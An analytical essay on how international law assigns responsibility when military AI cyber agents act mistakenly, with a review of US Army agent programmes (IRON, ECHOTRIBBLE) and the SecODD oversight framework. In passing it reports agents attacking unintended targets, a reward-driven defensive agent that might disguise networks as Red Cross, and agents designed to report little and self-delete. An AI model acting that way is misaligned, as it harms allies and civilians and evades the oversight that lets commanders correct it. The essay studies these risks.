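International law can hold a state responsible for harm even when no person deserves blame, so the victim may have a remedy despite a moral responsibility gap. Suppose a technician in state B's army types the wrong address and stops a fuel server in allied state A. The commands came from an ordinary server that B's army uses. A's AI agent wrongly concludes that an adversary, state C, has taken over that server, and disables it. Each ally has now damaged the other's system by mistake, and each may have broken the law.

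### Responsibility without intent

The basic rules are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Lawyers generally accept the articles as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state may still have a defence, such as consent or self-defence.

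B is clearly responsible for its technician's actions. An army is an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, according to *Note on the structure of articles*, part of a legal toolkit hosted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. If the technician worked for a private company, B would generally be responsible only if it had some form of authority over the work. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the operation, a test that Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have endorsed for cyber operations. A looser test, "overall control", applies only to organised groups.

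A's agent is a harder case, because an act of state must involve an action or omission by human beings. But people in A's armed forces chose to deploy the agent, let it reach outside their network and failed to stop it, so A is very unlikely to avoid responsibility on this ground. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* similarly argues that a state stays responsible for weapons through the commander who authorises their use, though it treats lethal systems that can rewrite their own rules as a special case.

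Neither state can defend itself merely by saying that it meant no harm. The Commission explains that a breach requires intent or damage only if the particular obligation does, and the ban on genocide, for example, requires intent. This is settled, but it is less clear which obligation B broke. An agreement on linking the two networks might forbid B to send commands to A's servers. B might also have violated A's sovereignty, though states disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations, and the UK denies that it is. The ban on intervention fits badly because it concerns coercion, and a typing error is not coercive.

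A state can also breach international law by staying silent. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. If B's staff realised within minutes that the command had reached the wrong server but told nobody, A could make a similar argument, although the danger would be far smaller.

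A meant to disable the machine, so its own breach is easier to establish. It can't rely on standing orders that allowed the agent to act, because a state's internal rules are no defence under international law. B's mistake doesn't cancel A's, so A owes B reparation for the disabled machine even though B may owe A reparation for the fuel server.

International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI is pushing the law away from intentions and towards effects, causation and foreseeability, because it is hard to establish the state of mind behind an opaque system's decision. This shift would barely change the basic responsibility of A and B, which seldom depends on intent, but it could matter much more for defences and crimes, which often depend on what people believed.

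### When a countermeasure is lawful

A might claim that disabling the server was a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoing state stop or repair the harm. Retorsion, by contrast, is unfriendly but lawful. If A suspended B's account on A's own network, it would normally need no special defence unless it had promised B access. Containment therefore raises far fewer legal problems between allies than an external response.

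A's claim fails on most of the conditions in the Commission's articles.

| Condition for a countermeasure | A's strike on B's server |
|---|---|
| The target state has committed a wrongful act | C did nothing. B's slip may have been wrongful, but A did not know about it |
| The measure is directed only at the responsible state | A meant to act against C and hit B |
| It is meant to make that state stop or repair the harm | A meant to stop C. B would probably have stopped if asked |
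| The injured state first asks the other to stop, gives notice and offers to negotiate | A contacted nobody |
| It is proportionate to the injury | Possibly, if the two servers were equally important |
| Its effects are reversible as far as possible | Yes if A switched the server off, but perhaps not if A wiped it |

Even if C really had hijacked the machine, as the agent believed, A's countermeasure could be valid against C and still wrong B. The Commission treats countermeasures as a defence only between the injured state and the wrongdoer, so they do not excuse a breach of an obligation owed to a third state. B must accept indirect effects, such as lost trade, if A has violated none of its rights. But disabling a server inside B is a direct effect, as was the 2008 disruption of servers in Germany.

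The remaining possibility is that A investigated carefully but still wrongly attributed the incident to C. The Commission holds that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of cyber law by an international group of experts, reaches the same conclusion. CCDCOE explains that, under the manual, a state should attribute an operation as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances. But a state that meets this standard and still takes a countermeasure against the wrong target has committed a wrongful act.

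This rule gives A a legal reason to care about its agent's error rate, because A would be responsible for every mistaken strike, even if the target had seemed likely to be the right party.

States use different terms for the certainty they need. Canada asks for reasonable grounds to believe that the accused state was responsible, and the Czech Republic for "sufficient certainty", according to CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, which collects national positions. Neither country says in its statement that a reasonable mistake would be excused. If the dispute reached a court, A would have to prove that it met the conditions. The standard of proof is unsettled, but courts have tended to look for clear and convincing evidence.

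### Calling the other state first

The duty to contact the other state could have prevented A's mistake. Article 52 requires an injured state to call on the wrongdoer to meet its obligations, to notify it of any decision to take countermeasures and to offer to negotiate. The article makes an exception for urgent measures needed to preserve the injured state's rights. The Commission had in mind cases such as a wrongdoer moving its money out of foreign banks before anyone could freeze it.

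Read literally, the exception lifts only the duties to notify and negotiate. A state would still have to call on the wrongdoer to stop, which could take one message. Some governments go further. Costa Rica said in 2023 that a state need not take any of these steps if doing so would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. Denmark accepts the general duty but doubts that a state can always comply during a cyber operation. Austria and the Czech Republic accept action without notice in urgent cases. The UK said in 2018 that it did not always have to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. Canada wants state practice to define the duty more precisely.

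Speed and secrecy are good reasons for these exceptions when the other state is an enemy that could hide or strike again, but weaker ones when the machine is in an allied country. A could suspend the account, which would remove much of the urgency, and then call B. Even if C had hijacked the machine, B could probably switch it off faster and more safely than A could from outside.

Brazil is more doubtful about countermeasures in general, and questions whether the Commission's rules on them are customary law. It also warns that attackers can disguise themselves and provoke responses against innocent parties. The Olympic Destroyer attack, which used forged clues pointing to North Korea, is a good example of such a disguise.

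Allies may also want to respond together. Estonia and Costa Rica accept that an uninjured state may sometimes take countermeasures to help an injured one. France rejects this, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. A third ally that joined A's strike on the supposed adversary would therefore have an even weaker legal case than A.

A could instead plead necessity, a defence that does not depend on B or C having done anything wrong. But under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A could have closed the link, so it would struggle to show that disabling B's server was the only way.

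### Mistakes in self-defence

States may use force in self-defence but not as a countermeasure. Suppose the agent reports that C is using a military base in B to shut down A's air defences during a missile attack, and A bombs the base. If the report is wrong, A has used force against an ally that never attacked it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the mistake could excuse A. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) examines the question through the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, after Iranian forces apparently mistook it for a missile. The law could excuse any honest mistake, or only those that were also reasonable. On the strictest view, no mistake makes the use of force lawful.

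The best argument for an excuse is that governments have to act on what they know at the time. If they had to be certain before defending themselves, they might have to wait until an enemy had destroyed their defences. But B did nothing to lose its protection. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and does not mention a belief that one has. In the *Oil Platforms* case in 2003, the International Court of Justice also described the requirement that self-defence be necessary as strict and objective.

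Excusing every honest mistake would be a bad rule because it would protect a government that sincerely believed its agent but had never checked whether the agent worked. Requiring the mistake to be reasonable gives states an incentive to test their systems and check with their allies. B still bears the loss when A makes a reasonable mistake, although the Commission's Article 27 leaves open the possibility of compensation even when a state has a valid defence.

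State practice is hard to interpret because governments often pay without admitting fault. The United States compensated victims' families after the *Vincennes* shootdown but did not accept legal liability. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) treats the wider consequences of such mistakes for the law of state responsibility as an open problem.

AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a reasonable belief. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* points out that most legal work on military AI has concerned conduct during war rather than the decision to use force. The law also gives little guidance on how much care a state must take with an AI system. A sensible minimum would be to require states to act in good faith and in a way that an outsider could recognise as reasonable, but the details still need to be worked out.

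Suppose two versions of A bomb the base on the same 95% estimate. The first tested its agent on hundreds of incidents, including allied mistakes, protected its data from tampering and gave the agent B's maintenance records. The second bought an agent that its maker had tested only on genuine attacks. Both are equally honest, but only the first has much basis for trusting the estimate. Even then, a 95% estimate that justifies suspending an account may not justify bombing an ally, especially if A could check by phone in two minutes.

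An agent's output is evidence, not a government's belief, so it matters whether the people involved acted reasonably. If an officer reviewed the estimate, a court could ask what the officer knew about the system and had time to check. If nobody reviewed it, the court would have to ask whether it was reasonable to let the agent act alone. If an enemy had corrupted the agent's training data, A might have a better excuse, but only if A had taken proper care to protect the data.

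### Cyber attacks in wartime

If A and C are already at war, the law of armed conflict governs A's operations as well. It requires A to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to take precautions when it attacks. These rules may do little to help B, because its army's server is not a civilian object. B would have to rely mainly on the ordinary rules of state responsibility. But if the server also supports a hospital, the wartime rules could protect the patients.

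The strictest duties apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the term to cyber operations reasonably expected to injure or kill people or damage or destroy objects. A majority of its experts also counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts, according to *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point.

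| What A's agent does to the server | Is it an attack on the majority's test? |
|---|---|
| Stops it until B restarts it | Probably not |
| Wipes software that B can reinstall | Probably not, though lawyers dispute whether data can count as an object |
| Ruins a part that B must replace | Yes |
| Stops it when patients will foreseeably be injured as a result | Yes |

The US Defense Department's test is instead whether the effects would count as a use of force if caused by physical means. Both tests depend on consequences, so the use of AI does not by itself turn an operation into an attack.

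If disabling the server is an attack, A must do everything feasible to verify that it is a military target, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), military lawyers Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers explain that verification is hard because a network address may have no visible connection to its users, civilians and soldiers often share equipment, and intruders hide behind other machines. Keeping an up-to-date list of allied addresses would be a fairly easy precaution, and A would have trouble explaining why its agent lacked one.

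Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies using the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. One considers the operation an attack and applies all these rules, while the other does not and recognises only a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Such a disagreement could encourage states to design operations that do great harm while staying just below the threshold of an attack, and it would be awkward for an alliance whose members share a single agent.

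A panel of experts that the Lieber Institute convened in September 2025 concluded that each state must meet its own legal obligations when it uses an ally's AI or the intelligence it produces. If another ally's system had identified the server as hostile, A would still have had to verify that.

Purely defensive agents cause fewer legal difficulties. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese explain in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that the rules on offensive operations become relevant once an agent hacks back. The one exception they identify is a defensive agent rewarded for reducing attacks, which might learn to disguise a military network as belonging to the Red Cross. The ban on misusing the Red Cross emblem appears to be absolute, so the state could breach it even if nobody intended or foresaw the disguise. It is still disputed whether an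 internet address or a website's hidden data can count as a protected sign.

### Why individuals may escape prosecution

A state can be responsible for a strike even if the people who ordered it committed no crime. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and those that involve attacking protected people or objects have generally required direct intent. An officer who believed that the server belonged to C's army did not intend to attack an ally or civilians.

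Suppose the server also supported a civilian hospital and patients died. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that the law should not simply accept the lack of a culprit. She is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who points out that soldiers already escape punishment for genuine accidents, such as when a normally reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller therefore thinks the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects such weapons to identify targets more accurately than people do.

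Bo objects that this comparison treats people and machines as separate when they usually work together. An agent may choose the target, an officer may approve it in seconds, and the people who labelled the training data may have introduced the original error. She also doubts that anyone can compare error rates properly while armed forces publish so little about human mistakes. That is a good reason not to assume either that machines will be more accurate or that they will widen the gap.

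She expects criminal law to give more attention to omissions, such as failing to supervise a system, and to people who knowingly take unjustified risks. Courts would ask what harm a developer or commander could have foreseen. Suppose a commander knows that an AI agent often confuses hospital servers with military ones, but lets it act without a check. Under a strict intent test, the commander may not have committed a war crime, because the aim was to hit military servers, but a risk-based test could cover the decision to let the agent act unchecked.

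These proposals would cover some recklessness that now goes unpunished, but courts would need to apply them to human-only operations too. Otherwise a commander might choose careless people over a careful agent. Bo also shares Elish's worry that operators will become moral crumple zones. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so people could only predict how judges would divide responsibility.

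Under existing law, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates would break the law and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. But an agent is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense, and lawyers disagree about how far this rule extends to machines. National military law may still allow A to discipline an officer for negligence when there has been no war crime.

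### What states have said about AI

No government seems to have publicly explained in 2025 or 2026 how these rules apply when an AI agent chooses the target of a cyber response. The national positions on countermeasures discussed above date from 2018 to 2024 and concern cyber operations in general. Most of the recent discussion has come from academics and military lawyers speaking for themselves. The experts at the 2025 Lieber Institute panel thought AI made existing duties more complex without necessarily changing the law, but their view does not bind any state.

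Allies need not wait for a global agreement. The Commission's rules mostly apply by default, and states may agree between themselves on special consequences for breaking an obligation. A and B could agree that either may suspend the other's accounts for an hour without breaching their network agreement, that neither will disable the other's machines without calling first, and that each will pay for damage its agents cause, regardless of fault.

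## What armed forces let AI agents decide in 2026

Armed forces publish little about what their AI agents may do without permission. US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, is a partial exception. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, discussed its agents several times in 2026. He said that the agents work on military networks every day, but that people hold all the risk. The Army is also paying for a trial of software that could block or isolate computers by itself, and it plans to build agents that attack enemy networks.

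### Agents at Army Cyber Command

In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people that builds agents and trains them for existing jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst (a specialist who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder). By August the command also had agents playing the attacker in security tests, and 17 "agentic mission elements" helping to search the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In the published remarks, Eubank doesn't say how many agents an element contains or what it may do when it finds an intruder.

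Eubank said in August that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". That statement makes humans accountable but doesn't specify who approves each action. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, quotes him as saying that humans were "in and on the loop". A person on the loop watches the system and can step in, but doesn't have to approve its actions before it takes them.

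In October Eubank said that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Each AI team checked in with a human team every day. Daily check-ins are far too infrequent for a person to approve every step, so people must either approve steps in between or let the agents take harmless ones, such as reading logs, without asking, and Eubank's remarks are consistent with both.

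Checking the agents' work will get harder as they do more. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If reviewing the work took a tenth of the officer's time, one person would need 13 working days to check two days of the agent's output.

The command also intends to relax its limits on the agents, and Eubank spoke of finding ways to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The agents first trained in a sealed test environment and then moved to the Army's part of the network. None had "strayed" by October, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), which is encouraging, but the task force was only six months old. An agent could stay within its permissions and still mistake an ally for an intruder.

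Eubank said the agents train to the same standard as people in the same jobs. That standard may miss some of the agents' weaknesses, because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones too, which isn't always true of AI agents. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) cites results from the evaluator METR, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to judge agents by their record on each task. That record would need updating when agents retrain after a mistake, as Eubank said they do, because retraining could change how they handle cases they used to get right.

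The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost, so the test scores of GPT-5.2 or Claude are a poor guide to how its agents would handle a suspicious login from an ally.

Other Army tools divide the work between AI and soldiers more clearly. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* says that NimbusAI finds possible threats, and soldiers assess them and decide how to respond. Another tool, Panoptic Junction, also identifies threats. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked in August how the Army could now "allow that to take action".

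### Automated defence with an undo button

In August 2026 the US Army asked companies for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action faster than a person could. Pugh said the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

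The request requires IRON to distinguish real threats from false positives and keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must be able to stop pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds and reverse commands the agents have already given. The system starts with seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to repairs of software flaws.

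Administrators can also set the confidence the system needs for each level of response. The rule for acting given earlier shows what those settings should be. If *q* is the probability that an adversary is responsible, *D* the cost of delay and *H* the cost of harming an ally, the system should act when

*q* > *H* / (*D* + *H*)

The costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Harm to the ally if mistaken | Confidence needed |
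|---|---|---|
| Block one address for ten minutes | A ninth of the cost of delay | 10% |
| Suspend one allied account | Equal to the cost of delay | 50% |
| Close the link to the allied army | 19 times the cost of delay | 95% |

These settings help only if the system's confidence is accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 incidents it scores at 95% turn out to be hostile. The Army could check this for common attacks, but it would have few allied errors to check against. IRON also has only two categories, threat and false positive, and neither covers an ally's error. The detector tests have the same gap.

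An undo function can restore the allied account but not the deliveries missed while it was suspended. The stop control works only on actions that are still pending, so a system that acts within a second of deciding would leave nothing to stop. A short compulsory delay before the more harmful actions would give operators more time to use the control.

In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). In the test described earlier, Amazon's own security agent treated at least a quarter of the harmless cases as hostile. The Army may get a different agent, but it should ask for the same error rate to be measured on its own network, with allied activity included.

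### ECHOTRIBBLE and agents that attack

ECHOTRIBBLE is the code name for a tool that would send AI agents through computer networks to find and disable targets. Army Cyber Command is developing it with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia.

According to the center's website, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Slides from an event in June describe a tool that, once installed on a laptop, searches the local network for more devices and builds a version of itself for each type. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that the organisers chose one company's bid on 8 October. In the slides, the prototype is due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That looks optimistic, because there was still no contract in October. According to Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that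 could strike enemy networks*, nobody outside the project knew at that point whether a working tool existed.

Other details come from documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for The Intercept article *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. According to a list of answers for contractors, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it completely or temporarily, or deleting it. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, reports that the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where. The agents would report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when they finished.

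The same Army is asking for very different things in defence and attack.

| | IRON | ECHOTRIBBLE, from the public and leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The Army's own networks | Other parties' networks |
| Human control | Adjustable thresholds and a way to stop pending actions | "Minimal human oversight" after people set the triggers |
| Reversal | An undo function | Temporary disabling is possible, but so is deletion |
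| Records | A complete audit trail | Few reports home, and the agents delete themselves |

Different purposes partly explain the contrast, since an attacker who sends back a detailed log is easier to detect. The Army may also have safeguards it did not describe to contractors. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about them.

Still, the secrecy would be a problem if an agent harmed an ally. The ally would find a broken server and few traces, and the American officer who took its call might not know that a US agent had been there. The Army could reduce the risk of such harm by giving each agent an up-to-date list of allied addresses to avoid, but an enemy who captured the agent would learn a good deal about the alliance from the list. Having the agent send a single encrypted report before deleting itself might be a better compromise.

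The experts who spoke to The Intercept were worried. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who runs a group campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, called such agents "incredibly dangerous" and noted that AI systems had knowingly attacked unintended targets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are an example, although nobody had built them as weapons. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked what path an agent would take to its target. If an enemy ran its attack from computers at an American water utility, the agent might take down the utility too.

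Anderson's question also applies to human operators, since the people who attacked the CIA's forum in 2008 disrupted more than 300 other servers. But that was one planned operation, whereas agents that copy themselves could repeat a bad choice on every network they entered before anyone noticed.

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, said that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. That is probably too sweeping for late 2026, because models can now reason well about other parties' motives. They have been less reliable at acting on what they understand, and an agent told to report as little as possible will seldom ask for a second opinion.

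### Which rules apply

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. But the 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not require that review for ECHOTRIBBLE. The exclusion was probably still in force in 2026, because in July *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing that the existing definitions needed an update.

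The law of armed conflict and the law on countermeasures apply to a state that uses cyber agents. The public military doctrine described earlier also requires a separate order for action outside the defended network, and the Defense Department's law-of-war manual calls for a legal review of weapons that use cyber capabilities.

These rules mostly govern whether an operation may go ahead. They matter less once an agent is running, because a general could approve one operation and the agent could then make thousands of decisions about which machine to enter next. If "minimal human oversight" means what it appears to mean, a person would approve the mission but would not be in the loop for those decisions.

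### The argument from speed

The best argument for letting agents act alone is that attackers will not wait for a defender to get permission. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then below a day in 2026.

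The article also argues that a reviewer who can't verify a machine's decisions slows the defence without making it safer. Its example is a Microsoft scheme in which American "digital escorts" entered changes to US government systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China. Many escorts didn't understand what they were entering. The article still supports keeping people involved in some decisions, and argues that policy should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

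In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for an exercise. It presented them with an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The group discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports Eubank's warning that if AI only assisted people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

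The exercise is weak evidence that delegation works. Its designers assumed that the attacks would outpace people, and many of the executives came from companies that sell automated defences. Public accounts don't mention any test of whether an agent would have distinguished the attacks from an ally's mistake. The exercise still led to IRON, so the assumption that attacks would outpace people has had practical consequences.

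The Zero Day Clock is a good reason to repair flaws quickly, but repairs usually involve no judgement about an ally. How fast an intruder moves between servers matters more to the duty officer. Suppose the intruder reaches a new server every 30 seconds and a call to the ally takes ten minutes. If the officer calls before doing anything, the intruder could reach 20 more servers. If an agent suspends the account within a second and the officer then calls, the intruder probably reaches none. If the user turns out to be an innocent ally, the ally loses about ten minutes of work.

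The same calculation weakens the case for automated external responses. Once the agent has suspended the account, the headquarters usually has time to find out who was using it. An exception would be an attack on a weapons network that the defenders could stop only by acting outside it. A mistake could also be most serious in that case.

Agents create risks even when they make good decisions. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents would give attackers more targets. An intruder who took over an agent with permission to suspend accounts could lock out an ally without forging a login.

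Armed forces may also delegate decisions to AI because their rivals do or are expected to. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which directs operations across the services, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is using it for attack and defence. Eubank and Pugh have cited adversaries' use of AI as a reason to move quickly. That concern is reasonable, but an enemy's willingness to accept more mistakes doesn't mean an alliance can tolerate as many.

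### SecODD and the limits of permission

Nichols and Eubank both leave the risk with human commanders. In *SecODD*, a proposal from October 2026, Kang, Yun and Choi try to specify what those commanders should have to prove. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A car might be allowed to drive itself only on certain roads and in good weather. Similarly, a cyber agent would be allowed to take certain actions on certain machines, at certain times and with certain kinds of data.

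The agent works in one of four modes, in which it gives advice, takes actions that people can quickly reverse, takes high-impact actions that people have authorised in advance, or stops. Its owners must measure the probability that a qualified person could override it within a set time. This improves on simply claiming that a human is in the loop, because regular drills would show whether the claim is true.

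Four technical requirements support this. The agent's decisions must go into a log that it cannot rewrite, and the people overseeing it must see what it proposes and what the consequences would be. Staff must rehearse reversing its actions and be able to halt it through at least two independent channels. Kang and colleagues call the wider set of conditions a "safe harbor", but meeting them provides evidence of proper care, not immunity from the law.

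One of their two examples resembles an ally's mistake. An agent sees software renaming huge numbers of files on an important server, mistakes an approved data migration for a ransomware attack and isolates the server, which disrupts a service that customers use. In the imagined audit, the logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time and staff can reverse the action, but the agent's permissions did not account for the planned migration. The remedy is to restrict the agent to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing, and to require two independent signs of an attack before it isolates anything.

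The two examples illustrate the method but do not test it. The paper also considers the rules in South Korea, where Kang works at the National Security Research Institute. The country's AI law and official security guidance set general principles, but do not yet specify which defensive actions an agent may take on its own or what evidence its owner must keep. This guidance is for organisations in general, so it is not evidence of what South Korea's armed forces allow.

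### The fuel server under SecODD

The headquarters could give its agent the following permissions.

| | The agent may act alone | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Ordinary accounts and servers at the headquarters | Medical and weapons systems, and anything on the allied network |
| Times | Normal watches | Planned maintenance, or any time the register of changes is unavailable |
| Data | Routine supply records | Secret operational plans |
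| Actions | Raise an alarm, slow traffic, suspend one account | Close the link or disable an allied machine |

At 02:14 the fuel server stops. The agent checks the register, finds no shutdown order, suspends the allied account and alerts the duty officer. If a technician mistyped an address, or nobody told the watch about an agreed shutdown, the officer can call the ally and restore the account. If an intruder stole the account, the suspension stops the intruder from using it.

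The fourth explanation is that the intruder was already inside the headquarters and forged the allied login. Suspending the account would then achieve almost nothing, and the officer might relax while the intruder carried on. The agent would still have acted within its permissions, kept a full log and chosen a reversible action, so its response could pass an audit despite being aimed at the wrong party.

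The agent's behaviour also depends on what counts as missing information. If it can only give advice when there is no change order, it will never suspend a stolen account, because intruders don't file change orders. If it is limited to advice only when the register is broken, it will suspend the account of every ally who forgets to file one. The second policy seems better for an action as mild as suspending one account. But an intruder could then disable the register to keep the agent from acting, so the officer should treat a register failure as a possible sign of attack.

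Kang and colleagues also propose a score for how much accountability falls on the agent's owner after an action:

*L* = *α* × (outside permissions) + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × (safe harbor broken)

Each of the two terms written in words equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and *P* is the probability that a person could have overridden the agent in time. The owner's policy sets the three weights. If every weight is 1 and officers manage to override the agent in 90% of drills, suspending the account scores 0.1 and closing the whole link without permission scores at least 1.1.

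But the suspension scores 0.1 whether the account belonged to an intruder or a careless ally, because the score measures how well the owner supervised the action, not whether the agent was right or how much harm it did. The formula also applies only to actions the agent has taken, so it does not directly identify an agent that watches an intruder use an ally's account and does nothing. The headquarters would need to measure wrong actions and failures to act separately, using incidents like those in the matched test proposed earlier.

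The proposal also leaves out allies. Its list of responsible parties includes the agent's owner, its supplier, outside security contractors, cloud companies and insurers, but not a partner whose work the agent interrupts. An alliance could add the partner, with a duty to keep its change orders up to date and the authority to demand an explanation. The partner would also need to be notified sooner than the proposal's first deadline, which gives 24 hours to report to an official registry. Otherwise, an allied army could go a full day without knowing why it had lost its account.
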